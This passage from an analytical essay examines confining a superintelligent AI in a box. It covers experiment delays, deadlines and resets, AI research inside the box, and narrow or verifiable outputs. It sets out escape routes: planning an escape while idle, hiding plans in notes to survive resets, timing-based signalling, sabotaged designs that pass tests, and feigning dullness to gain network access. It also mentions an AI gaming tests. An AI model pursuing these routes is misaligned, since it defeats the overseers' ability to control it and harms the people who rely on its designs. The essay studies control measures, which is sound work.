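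The formula treats the number of experiments as fixed, but a better scientist may need fewer. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a mind a thousand times faster would not produce technology a thousand times faster. But they argue that thinking can partly replace testing, because old observations sometimes already contain the answer. For example, Einstein completed the general theory of relativity in 1915, and its first test on new data came with the eclipse of 1919. The theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so on their account careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse.

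Some of their other suggestions would still work in a box. A confined system could design quicker tests, or combine several questions in one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards. It could also recommend a design that works whichever theory is right, as engineers did when they gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Other suggestions depend on equipment that responds quickly to the AI's instructions, which a box rules out by design. Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast software, which engineers release half-finished and then repair, with space probes, which engineers perfect before launch because every experiment is so expensive. Confinement pushes all of the system's science towards the space-probe approach.

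If better thinking eliminated half the experiments and the exchanges that go with them, the boxed laboratory project would take 351 days, which is 2.8 times faster than humans. With the same reduction, an unboxed system with *k* at 3 would finish in 101 days. Kelly would reply that existing observations do not contain the answer to problems such as ageing. He is probably right about some problems and wrong about others, and nobody can say in advance which. Einstein is also a favourable case, since precise measurements of the planets already existed for him to explain.

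### Why a connected AI escapes most of the room

Gwern finds little use for the room and asks whether the same is true of a fast AI. This AI is an emulated human brain, a copy of a brain's workings that runs on a computer, perhaps hundreds of times faster than the original. Gwern thinks the comparison fails because most of the room's drawbacks come from isolation and ageing, and only a few from the gap in speed.

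An emulation with an internet connection can ask a question at any time. A web page that loads in one second takes six minutes of the emulation's own time, but that is still a shorter wait than a person in the room has before the door opens. The emulation also uses the world's power stations and chip factories, so it doesn't need to bring a year's supplies. And it does not age, whereas a human who took a dozen doctorates in the room would spend the best years of their life there.

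While one experiment runs, the AI can also work on another problem, or slow itself down if it has nothing useful to do. Gwern compares this to how computer makers built machines that did more things at once when processors stopped getting much faster.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* connects the same idea to a counterpart of Amdahl's law that John Gustafson published in 1988. Gustafson's law measures how much more work the extra power can do in the same time, whereas Amdahl's measures how much sooner a fixed task will finish. The amount of work can keep growing after the speedup on a fixed task has reached its cap.

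Gwern suspects that people who mock the idea of powerful "brains in a box" are picturing an AI stuck in the room. That criticism of them would be fair for an ordinary AI product. But boxing deliberately puts the AI back in the room, so the question is how many of the drawbacks return.

Confinement brings back slow communication, and the delay can be worse than in the original. At 365 times human speed, a two-day screening is equivalent to a two-year wait, twice the longest wait for the room's door. The system still does not age, and it keeps most of its infrastructure because somebody outside keeps the power on and replaces broken parts.

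A confined system also keeps the advantage of switching between tasks, provided the owner supplies more than one. The laboratory project takes 701 days but needs only about one day of the system's thinking, so the system has time for roughly 640 such projects side by side. Each would still take 701 days, but the owner would get hundreds of results instead of one.

Those projects would need 640 sets of furnaces and instruments, as well as people to screen the messages. If each exchange takes a screener two full days of work, one project uses 100 days of a screener's time, and 640 projects would keep about 90 people busy throughout. For an owner with many problems to solve, the box's delay therefore becomes mostly a wage cost. DeBardeleben warns that an organisation could run millions of hours of AI work and still make little progress if its laboratories and reviewers cannot keep up with the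 output. A connected system would have the same trouble with laboratories, but fewer people would have to read its messages.

### Waiting leaves time to plan

A project can stall for lack of data while the system working on it keeps thinking. At a millionfold speed, one outside day amounts to about 2,700 years of thought. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which a mind at that speed does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet, long enough for the mind to read a couple of scientific papers.

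Nobody has built a system that thinks a million times faster than a person, and one common argument for such figures, based on clock speeds, is weak. It compares the brain's synapses, which fire at most about a hundred times a second, with computer chips, whose clocks tick a billion times a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that a single tick does not correspond to any useful piece of computation. On one widely used AI chip, one access to the nearest memory takes about thirty ticks. Speed of output is a better guide. In Hackenburg's persuasion experiments, the AI wrote roughly 500 times as many words per second as the debaters did, although writing quickly is not the same as solving hard problems quickly. The argument about waiting does not depend on a millionfold advantage, because at 365 times human speed a week's delay already gives the system the equivalent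 of seven years to think.

Some of that thinking helps the owner, because the system can prepare for every likely result of an experiment and have its next request ready when the data arrive. But a system that wanted to get out could use the same time to plan its escape, which requires no physical experiments. It could consider how the gatekeeper reacted to earlier answers, or look for advice whose side effects would free it, as Vinge's prisoner does. Slow experiments make a boxed system less useful to its owner much more than they reduce the time it has to work against the box, so the fact that it would mostly be waiting is not reassuring.

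Unlimited time does not guarantee unlimited progress, though. Vinge remarked that a mind that was merely fast would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. He did not explain why, but at his millionfold speed, a few weeks is tens of thousands of years with hardly any news. DeBardeleben describes a small experimental parallel. Pal and colleagues ran an AI system that generated scientific ideas, linked them in a network, and built on the result up to 2,000 times. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts and finding new connections, but the new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point. A system planning its escape with few facts about the building or the staff might stop making progress in a similar way. The comparison is loose, since Pal's system was far from superhuman and was not trying to outwit anyone.

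### Deadlines and resets

The simplest way to take away the planning time is to pause the system while it waits for data, since a paused program does no thinking. The owner loses almost no work this way if there is a single project, because the system had nothing useful to do until the data came. But the loss would be large with hundreds of projects, because the system could otherwise work on some while waiting for data from others.

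In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered setting a deadline for each answer and resetting the system after each one. Both measures limit how long any one line of thought can continue.

The laboratory project needs 400 days of human thinking over fifty exchanges, or eight days for each. At 365 times human speed, the system does eight days of thinking in about half an hour, so an owner could set a deadline that stops it after half an hour each time and lose nothing. Without the deadline, each exchange takes about 14 outside days, including the experiments and screening, which gives the system about 14 years to think. The deadline cuts this thinking time to eight days. The mathematical project needs a longer deadline because each exchange requires 198 days of thinking, which take the system about 13 hours. A deadline that lets it finish the mathematics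 therefore also gives it about half a year of thinking time to use as it likes.

Choosing the deadline is hard because the owner has to know how much thinking a question needs, and nobody knows that for an unsolved problem. The deadline also has to shrink as the system speeds up. At a millionfold speed, one minute allows almost two years of thought, and eight days' worth takes less than a second. Limiting the number of operations the computer performs would be safer than limiting time, because faster hardware would not increase the allowance. Even so, either limit would apply to useful thinking and scheming alike, and a system that answered the question early could spend the remainder on something else.

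A reset returns the system to a saved starting state, so it remembers nothing of the previous exchange. It cannot learn about the gatekeeper over months or add a little to a plan each day. It also has to catch up on the project after every reset, but it does this quickly. If catching up took a human 20 days, the system could do it fifty times in less than three days in total, and the laboratory project would take 704 days instead of 701.

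The weakness of resetting the system is that it needs notes to catch up on a long project, and the obvious author of those notes is the system itself. It could hide a plan among the furnace temperatures and so pass it from one session to the next. Staff could write or screen the notes instead, but that adds to the delay the owner was trying to keep down. A reset also leaves changes in the outside world in place, such as a new machine that an earlier answer persuaded the owner to buy.

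Resets also do little against a plan that is short enough to work out again from scratch in each session. A system that starts from the same state with similar notes will tend to reason in similar ways, so it may guess what its earlier sessions decided without any message from them. The risk depends on how much thinking the deadline allows. With eight days per session, the system may never finish a plan that takes a month to devise, but the half-year that the mathematical project needs would give it enough time in every session.

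## What a boxed system could discover without a laboratory

While a boxed system waits for experiments, it can discover only what it can work out from whatever its owners put in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares think old observations sometimes already contain the answer to a scientific question, while Kelly thinks they do not for problems such as ageing. People were arguing about how much can be learned from existing evidence long before any AI could do research.

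### A message from slow aliens

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story in which humanity is the boxed system. In its world, the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests, and potential Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Each change conveys one bit of information, because there are only two possibilities, brighter or dimmer. The changes stop after seven weeks, by which time humanity has received 4,194,304 bits.

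People work out that the bits form a grid, something like a picture, and spend ten years on theories of what it shows. A second grid then arrives, and a third ten years after that. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. They have used a handful of video frames to work out much of the physics of a universe with five dimensions of space.

The alien senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and the humans conclude that they live in a simulation on the senders' computer. The humans hide how clever they are, persuade the aliens to give them network access, and escape. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a ratio of about 60 billion to one, compared with a million to one for Vinge's prisoner. The ten human years between two pictures last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens.

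Yudkowsky argues that people, Einstein included, extract very little of the information in their observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would do so only as a hypothesis "under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's theory.

He accepts that there is a limit. Each additional bit can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about anything it is not correlated with. He objects that people hear about a limit and assume it is close to what humans already achieve.

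The humans in the story, though, already have telescopes, computers and centuries of mathematics before the first star flickers, and their minds evolved among solid objects that move. They read the message by adapting what they already know, so they are more like a boxed AI with a large library than a blank mind with a webcam. They also work out the senders' psychology, which is one reason an owner might want to keep data about people out of the AI's library.

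### What a few frames of an apple show

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal assumes that the system can decode the image file and easily do the mathematics. The first picture then rules out a vast number of possible worlds. A second picture, in which the apple has turned slightly, suggests that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object, because points near its middle shift further than points near its edge. With a third picture, the system can compare speeds and notice that they change.

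After that, each frame adds less. A few more make constant acceleration nearly certain, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20. Sharper pictures don't help if they show the wrong thing, which titotal compares to using an expensive camera in a dark room with its lens cap on.

None of the frames reveals why the apple falls. titotal lists several explanations that fit them equally well:

- the camera is on a spaceship that accelerates at a constant rate;
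- the ground exerts a constant force on everything;
- objects have an unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground;
- objects naturally accelerate unless something stops them.

Newton's explanation is that masses attract each other. To accept it, the system would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lies out of view. Two apples falling side by side seem to be evidence against Newton, because they do not visibly move towards each other. They do attract each other, but so weakly that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in empty space would take more than a day to meet. (titotal's figure of five days comes from an arithmetic slip that does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls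 of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Evidence for general relativity is even harder to get. The oddity in Mercury's orbit that the theory explained is only about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers needed generations of measurement to find it. titotal also tricked readers of the essay by using computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass. The code that produced them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a system that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

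Some readers defended Yudkowsky. A good reasoner favours the simpler of two theories that predict the same picture, and one commenter argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when both are written as equations, even though it is much harder to compute. titotal replied that someone who programs a falling apple would use neither theory and would just give it a constant acceleration. Another commenter pointed out that real apples need chemistry and nuclear physics. A system that worked out which laws of physics can produce living things might therefore have grounds to prefer laws like ours, but only if it can assume that it is looking at a real apple.

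The spaceship on titotal's list also lends Yudkowsky some support. Einstein developed general relativity from the idea that a person in a closed cabin could not tell steady acceleration from gravity. A system that noticed the same ambiguity in the apple's fall would have found Einstein's starting point and might well go on to invent the theory, but it would still have no evidence for preferring that theory to the alternatives.

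Yudkowsky mostly claims that an AI could think of the right theory, and titotal mostly questions whether it would have reason to believe it. An owner who wants an alloy that works needs both the right theory and reason to believe it. titotal concludes that even the most intelligent system needs observations suited to the question, which often require equipment built for the purpose. Given the same information, an AI could have discovered the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did, but it would still have needed the experiments.

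### Counting the bits

A small example shows what fast thinking can and cannot do. Suppose that a turbine alloy keeps cracking, and that there are 1,024 possible explanations, all equally likely. A yes-or-no result that splits them evenly supplies one bit and leaves 512. After *b* bits, the number left is

1,024 / 2^*b*

so ten bits are enough to find the cause.

Now suppose the library in the box contains six bits of evidence about the cracking. That cuts the 1,024 possible explanations by a factor of 64, to 16. A system that thinks 365 times faster than a human gets to those 16 sooner, and one that thinks a million times faster gets there even sooner. Neither can narrow the list further, because the last four bits have to come from the foundry.

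The apple is an extreme case of the same problem. The standard rule for weighing two theories, A and B, against new evidence is

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true) / (probability of the evidence if B is true)

Newton's and Einstein's theories predict motions for a falling object that differ by roughly one part in a billion, and one pixel of a webcam picture covers perhaps a millimetre. Both theories therefore give the picture the same probability, so none of the more than seven million bits in an uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels helps to choose between them. Later frames do not change the odds either, because both theories give each of those the same probability too.

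Better reasoning can still save a lot of time, because people seldom get everything out of the evidence they have. Suppose that a human team reads the same library but misses some connections between papers and extracts only three of the six bits. The team is left with 128 explanations and needs seven more experiments, whereas the system needs four. In the previous section's boxed laboratory project, each round of experiment and screening took about 14 days, so three fewer rounds would save six weeks.

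The choice of experiments matters even more. A foundry that checked the 1,024 explanations one at a time would need about 500 tests on average, but only ten if each test ruled out half of the remaining explanations. Such tests do not always exist, but a system with years of its own time between results can search for them thoroughly.

In this example, Kelly and titotal are right about the four missing bits, and Yudkowsky is right about the three bits the team overlooked. Real fields differ in how much evidence people have collected and how much of it they have overlooked.

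### What different sciences need from outside

By 2026, AI systems had done enough research to allow a rough comparison between fields. None of the systems described below ran in a box, and their developers could give them tools, fresh data and help at any time. Although the cases show which fields need little from outside, they do not show what a boxed system has achieved.

| Kind of work | What the box would have to contain | What would still have to come in |
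|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | The literature and a computer | Problems to work on |
| Analysis of existing data | The literature and a copy of the data | Newer data, and laboratory tests of whatever the system finds |
| AI research | Training data and a great deal of computing power | Fresh data from people, and reports of how models do in use |
| Chemistry, materials science and most of biology | The literature, data and simulation software | The result of nearly every decisive test |

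### Pure thought

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls "the two big open problems in optimization". Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. For example, a foundry with limited nickel and furnace time might use it to decide how much of each alloy to cast.

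One of the solutions is a new, strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps it needs stays below a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the input numbers have. Mathematicians already had efficient methods, but the number of steps within which those were guaranteed to finish grew with the number of digits.

The other solution concerns the geometry of these problems. The limits of a linear program enclose a shape with flat faces, and if there is a best plan, one can usually be found at a corner. The widely used simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that for a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions, any corner can be reached from any other in at most *n* − *d* steps. For a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, that gives three steps, enough to reach the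 opposite corner.

Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's conjecture in 2010, but the paths in his counterexample were only about 5% longer than Hirsch's limit. As Huiberts explains, researchers then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in *n* and *d* always limits the number of steps. They disagreed about whether it was true. OpenAI's model disproved it by showing that in some shapes the distance between corners grows faster than any polynomial. So no method that only moves along the edges of the original shape can be fast on every problem, and the new algorithm must work in some other way.

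Either problem can be stated on a page, and the work requires no measurements. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the model used, what its instructions were, or how much researchers steered it. The steering matters most for a box, because each piece of advice is an exchange that staff would have to screen. At two days each, five exchanges would take ten days, but 500 would take 1,000 days, as long as the human team spent on the whole mathematical project in the previous section.

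An earlier proof seems to have needed very little steering. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. The conjecture says that if no single broken link can split a network, one can choose a set of loops in it that together use every link exactly twice. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that all it took was telling the model not to give up. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon found the proof surprisingly short. Such encouragement could pass through even a very narrow channel, since it contains no facts about the world.

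These results are part of a much larger body of work. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, listed 188 papers in 103 groups as of October 7. The papers cover theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and related subjects, and all came from one unreleased OpenAI model. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, many connected to questions Kalai had posed or studied. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic found in November needed no laboratory either.

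Human mathematicians supplied many of the questions, and a boxed system would have to be given them. Because questions are short, the owner can load hundreds at the start. A boxed system should therefore come closest to matching an unboxed one in mathematics.

### Data that already exist

Biology depends on measurements, but biologists have already published an enormous number of them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, which would equal about ten years of full-time work for one biologist if an agent got as much done in an hour as a biologist does, which nobody has shown.

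The agents found the system without a new experiment because other people had already sequenced the DNA. But as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Similarity to known enzymes can suggest a function, but someone has to make the enzymes and watch what they do to confirm it. A boxed AI with the same databases could plausibly have got as far as the agents did, and would then have had to wait for a laboratory.

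The discovery also led to a dispute over priority. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* in September that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

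The outcome affects how much the case proves, as well as who gets credit. If the agents found the system by searching the databases with only general instructions, the case is good evidence that existing data contain discoveries that people have missed. If somebody pointed them to the right place, it is much weaker evidence, because the most valuable information came from a person. A box could make such disputes easier to settle, because its owner controls and can record everything that goes in. An outsider could then check whether a hint was in the training data, the library or a message from staff.

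There are general reasons to expect more finds of this kind. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) describes how the software for analysing scientific data has fallen behind the growth of the data. Many widely used tools began as code that a small academic team wrote for a single paper, with little time for testing or maintenance. OpenAI sells coding agents and has an interest in presenting this as a problem they can solve, but the problem is familiar in genomics. In terms of the alloy example, laboratories have already collected data containing many bits that nobody has extracted.

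A boxed system could make discoveries from a copy of existing data, but the copy is difficult to make and maintain. Public DNA archives are far too large for a few portable drives, and they grow every day, so a copy immediately starts to go out of date. The owner also has to guess which databases the system will need. If the system finds an odd sequence in a soil bacterium, it can look up where the sample came from only if someone has already loaded that record. Otherwise it has to ask for the record and wait, while an unconfined system could look it up directly.

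### Work that needs matter

Drugs, batteries and turbine alloys all need physical tests. Autonomous laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, are meant to speed up those tests. The best-known early example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which Szymanski and colleagues described in *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Inorganic Materials* (2023). In 17 days of continuous work, it tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, and the researchers reported that it made 41 of them.

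The robots worked through more than three targets a day, but other chemists disputed what they had made. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues concluded that the run had discovered no new materials. They found the automated reading of the X-ray measurements unreliable. They also argued that many of the predicted compounds were probably versions of known ones in which the atoms are less neatly ordered than the calculations assumed.

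A boxed system could help with the part of that problem that requires only reasoning. If staff brought in the raw X-ray measurements, a careful system might notice that a known, disordered compound explained them just as well. It could not always tell which explanation was right, because two compounds can produce nearly the same pattern. In those cases, someone would have to measure the sample another way.

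The field has advanced since 2023, but making and testing molecules is still the main difficulty, according to *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*. Its author, Connor Coley, is a chemical engineer at MIT who builds such systems. AI has made it much faster to design molecules, and Coley argues that ideas are no longer in short supply. Some molecules take months or years to make, and those that AI scores highest often disappoint when chemists test them. Coley calls the distance between a design and a tested substance the "execution gap".

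As a graduate student, Coley worked on a project in which a robotic platform made drug molecules through reactions designed by an AI. The platform worked, but only within narrow limits. AI-written recipes leave out details that a machine needs, a problem Coley compares to a classroom game in which children tell a robot, step by step, how to make a sandwich. Powders stick, some liquids are too thick to pour, and some intermediate products are too delicate to handle. Today's best autonomous laboratories work quickly and reliably, but only on questions their equipment can test.

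All of this slows unboxed systems too, so it affects how much a box delays research. The time formula in the previous section used a factor, *k*, for how much free access to laboratories shortens the outside steps. If robots can already do the experiment, *k* may be 3 or more, and confinement slows the work a great deal. If no robot can do it, a person has to work at the bench whether or not the AI is boxed, and *k* is close to 1. Coley thinks the new molecules the world most needs are probably beyond today's push-button systems. If so, confinement currently causes the least delay in some of the most valuable chemistry.

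That would change if the execution gap closed. Coley imagines laboratories so capable that requesting a physical experiment would feel much like requesting a long simulation. An unconfined system could then run one experiment after another without human help, while a boxed one would still wait for staff to screen each request and result. Better robots would therefore increase the research speed lost to confinement, even if the boxed system itself didn't change.

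Coley also warns against judging an autonomous laboratory by how many experiments it runs rather than how quickly it learns. This favours careful reasoning, which a boxed system can still do. A laboratory that runs a thousand badly chosen tests may gain less useful information than one that runs ten good ones, and a boxed system has plenty of time to choose them.

### AI research fits inside the box

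AI research is experimental, but most of its experiments are computations. A researcher can test a new training method by training a small model with it and measuring the result, without growing cells or running a furnace. A boxed system with enough computing power could therefore form, test and revise hypotheses without sending any messages across the boundary.

The system would keep much of its speed advantage in this field, where progress could also make the system or its successor more capable. This is both an opportunity and a danger for the owner, and most worries about an intelligence explosion concern this kind of work.

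AI companies now measure how much research their systems can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In March they completed 23%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest use reached $23,000 a day.

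Human help is still common on longer tasks. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the agent were boxed, each intervention would be an exchange across the boundary. Somebody would still have to read what the agent had done and decide what it should do next, even though staff would not need to carry anything to a laboratory.

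These figures may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Success on single tasks does not necessarily speed up research as a whole. An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), cautions that AI research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably lag behind measures such as code written or experiments run. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In August, the company's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since records began in January 2025. But they also had more computing power, which, as The Rundown AI points out, makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate.

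Google was more sceptical about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the process. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article in Decrypt, reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's long-run trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

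A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. In an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He added that full recursive self-improvement is still far away. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents at the lab now control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The lab has not disclosed how large that part is.

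The two accounts are easier to reconcile if computing power limits the speed of research. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for training runs. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast agents would only double its speed. Agents could therefore contribute to every part of a new model while progress remained far from explosive. Google's October finding deserves more weight than one executive's remark because it came from a formal assessment, but the lab was changing quickly, and the situation may have changed between the two statements.

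Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses computing power in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), calling it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That number gives an idea of how large a box for AI research would have to be. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months, however fast the system could think.

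A single computer in a locked room could therefore do only small-scale AI research. In four months, one such chip could complete a training run of 10²² operations, a ten-thousandth the size of a run of 10²⁶. The system could learn a lot from small runs about which methods work, but it would need a data centre to train a successor on the scale of current models. The owner decides how much hardware goes into the box, and can therefore limit AI research in a way that isn't possible for mathematics, where a brilliant idea may need hardly any computing.

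That control weakens with time. Kaplan also writes that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. If a boxed system found a training method that needed a tenth of the operations, the same hardware could do ten times as much training. An owner who only wants alloys could forbid AI research without losing anything. Enforcing the ban would be harder, because the system could think about better training methods while the furnace was firing and would need the chips only to test them.

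## Checking answers before they leave the box

A boxed system's discovery can't benefit its owner or do harm until an answer leaves the box and somebody acts on it. The owner therefore has to decide which answers to use, even though the system often understands them far better than any person does.

### Alice's hands

On the If Anyone Builds It page about boxing, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose owners bury its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them. This AI is "safe, but useless", because a system that cannot affect the world cannot cure cancer. To get any benefit, the owners have to open a channel to the outside.

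Suppose the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who hopes to get new technology from it. If the technology is beyond anything people could invent, Alice will have to take many steps she does not fully understand, mixing, building and switching on whatever the AI has designed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI can then act in the physical world through Alice.

An AI could do enormous damage from inside a box that worked perfectly, even if Alice were immune to persuasion and, unlike the gatekeepers who lost to Yudkowsky, never opened it. Suppose the AI gives her a recipe for a turbine alloy that passes every test at the foundry but cracks after three years of service, when thousands of turbines contain it. A more suspicious person would have done no better, because nothing in the test results was suspicious. The same failure could occur without any hostility if the AI designed the alloy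 only to pass the tests.

Alice could refuse to build anything she does not understand. That would be a real defence, and the machine would still be useful, because an explanation is often much easier to follow than to find. But she would lose the inventions furthest beyond human ability. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking those inventions to examining a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick the examiners.

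The dilemma is convincing in the extreme cases of the buried computer and the person who builds machines that nobody understands. But some answers fall between these extremes because they are useful and people can check them. The value of a boxed superintelligence depends largely on how many such answers there are.

### Narrowing the output

An owner can look for that middle ground by making each answer very small. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered restricting an oracle's output in their 2012 paper. Suppose that the system may reply only "yes", "no" or "unknown". A choice among *n* possibilities conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, so each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A one-megabyte design contains eight million bits, and to get it out the system would need about

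8,000,000 / 1.58 ≈ 5 million answers

If staff spent two days screening each one, as in the earlier laboratory project, this would take more than 27,000 years.

Narrowing the output leaves no room for a blueprint, a computer program or a two-hour plea for freedom. It also stops the AI from fitting many claims into a conversation, which is what made the AI in Hackenburg's experiments so persuasive. Alice can no longer follow instructions blindly, because she has to come up with the plan herself and can only ask the AI about it.

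The system still chooses which answer to give. If Alice asks whether to cast alloy A or alloy B, the system needs only one bit to recommend the one that will crack. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select one option out of about a million. The number of bits limits how precisely the system can steer its owner, but the damage from a wrong answer depends on what the owner does with it.

The limit also disappears if questions take little effort to ask. A program that asked one question a second would collect five million answers in 58 days, and an impatient owner has good reason to write such a program. A system that chooses when to reply can also send information through the length of the delay, so the box would have to release every answer after a fixed interval.

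In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to stop the system from choosing which answer to give. He imagines a genie that hates humanity and sits in a bottle behind a filter. The genie writes a mathematical proof, and the filter checks it and tells people only whether it is valid. People first ask for a proof of a certain length, then for one of that length that begins with 0, and so on, digit by digit. This gives them the shortest proof the genie could find or, if several are equally short, the first in alphabetical order, so the genie can't choose among valid proofs. The simple version needs about two questions for each bit, and Christiano thought a cleverer one could extract a proof of length one trillion with about 80 questions.

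But the genie can still influence which proof people end up with, or which question they ask next, by withholding certain proofs. Christiano hoped to prevent this with rewards and punishments, but after readers objected he added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". A later essay, *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, proposes a more powerful checker that questions the AI repeatedly, using random numbers the AI cannot see, but treats strategic withholding as a potentially fatal obstacle. An owner could decide in advance what to ask after every possible reply, so that withholding a proof could not lead to an unplanned question, but this requires knowing most of the plan before starting.

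Both schemes also need a filter that can identify a correct answer. Nobody has such a filter for cancer cures, and Christiano warned that if most possible cures are dangerous, a cure might be dangerous even if the genie had no part in choosing it.

### A proof that needs no trust

A reliable check shows whether an answer is correct, whatever the motives of whoever produced it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro base their case for controlling AI on this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that checking a proof takes little computation.

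The foundry's casting schedule is an everyday example. Alice can add up the nickel and furnace time to confirm that a proposed schedule stays within the limits. A list of prices, one for each scarce resource, can prove that no other schedule would be worth more. Both checks take only simple arithmetic, and they work even if a hostile system wrote the schedule and the prices.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 tested this idea on a far larger scale. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, released it on November 20. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks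 every step. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that it met four conditions:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the work behind it more than a year before the proof existed.
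- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported file.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Every step is valid.** Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

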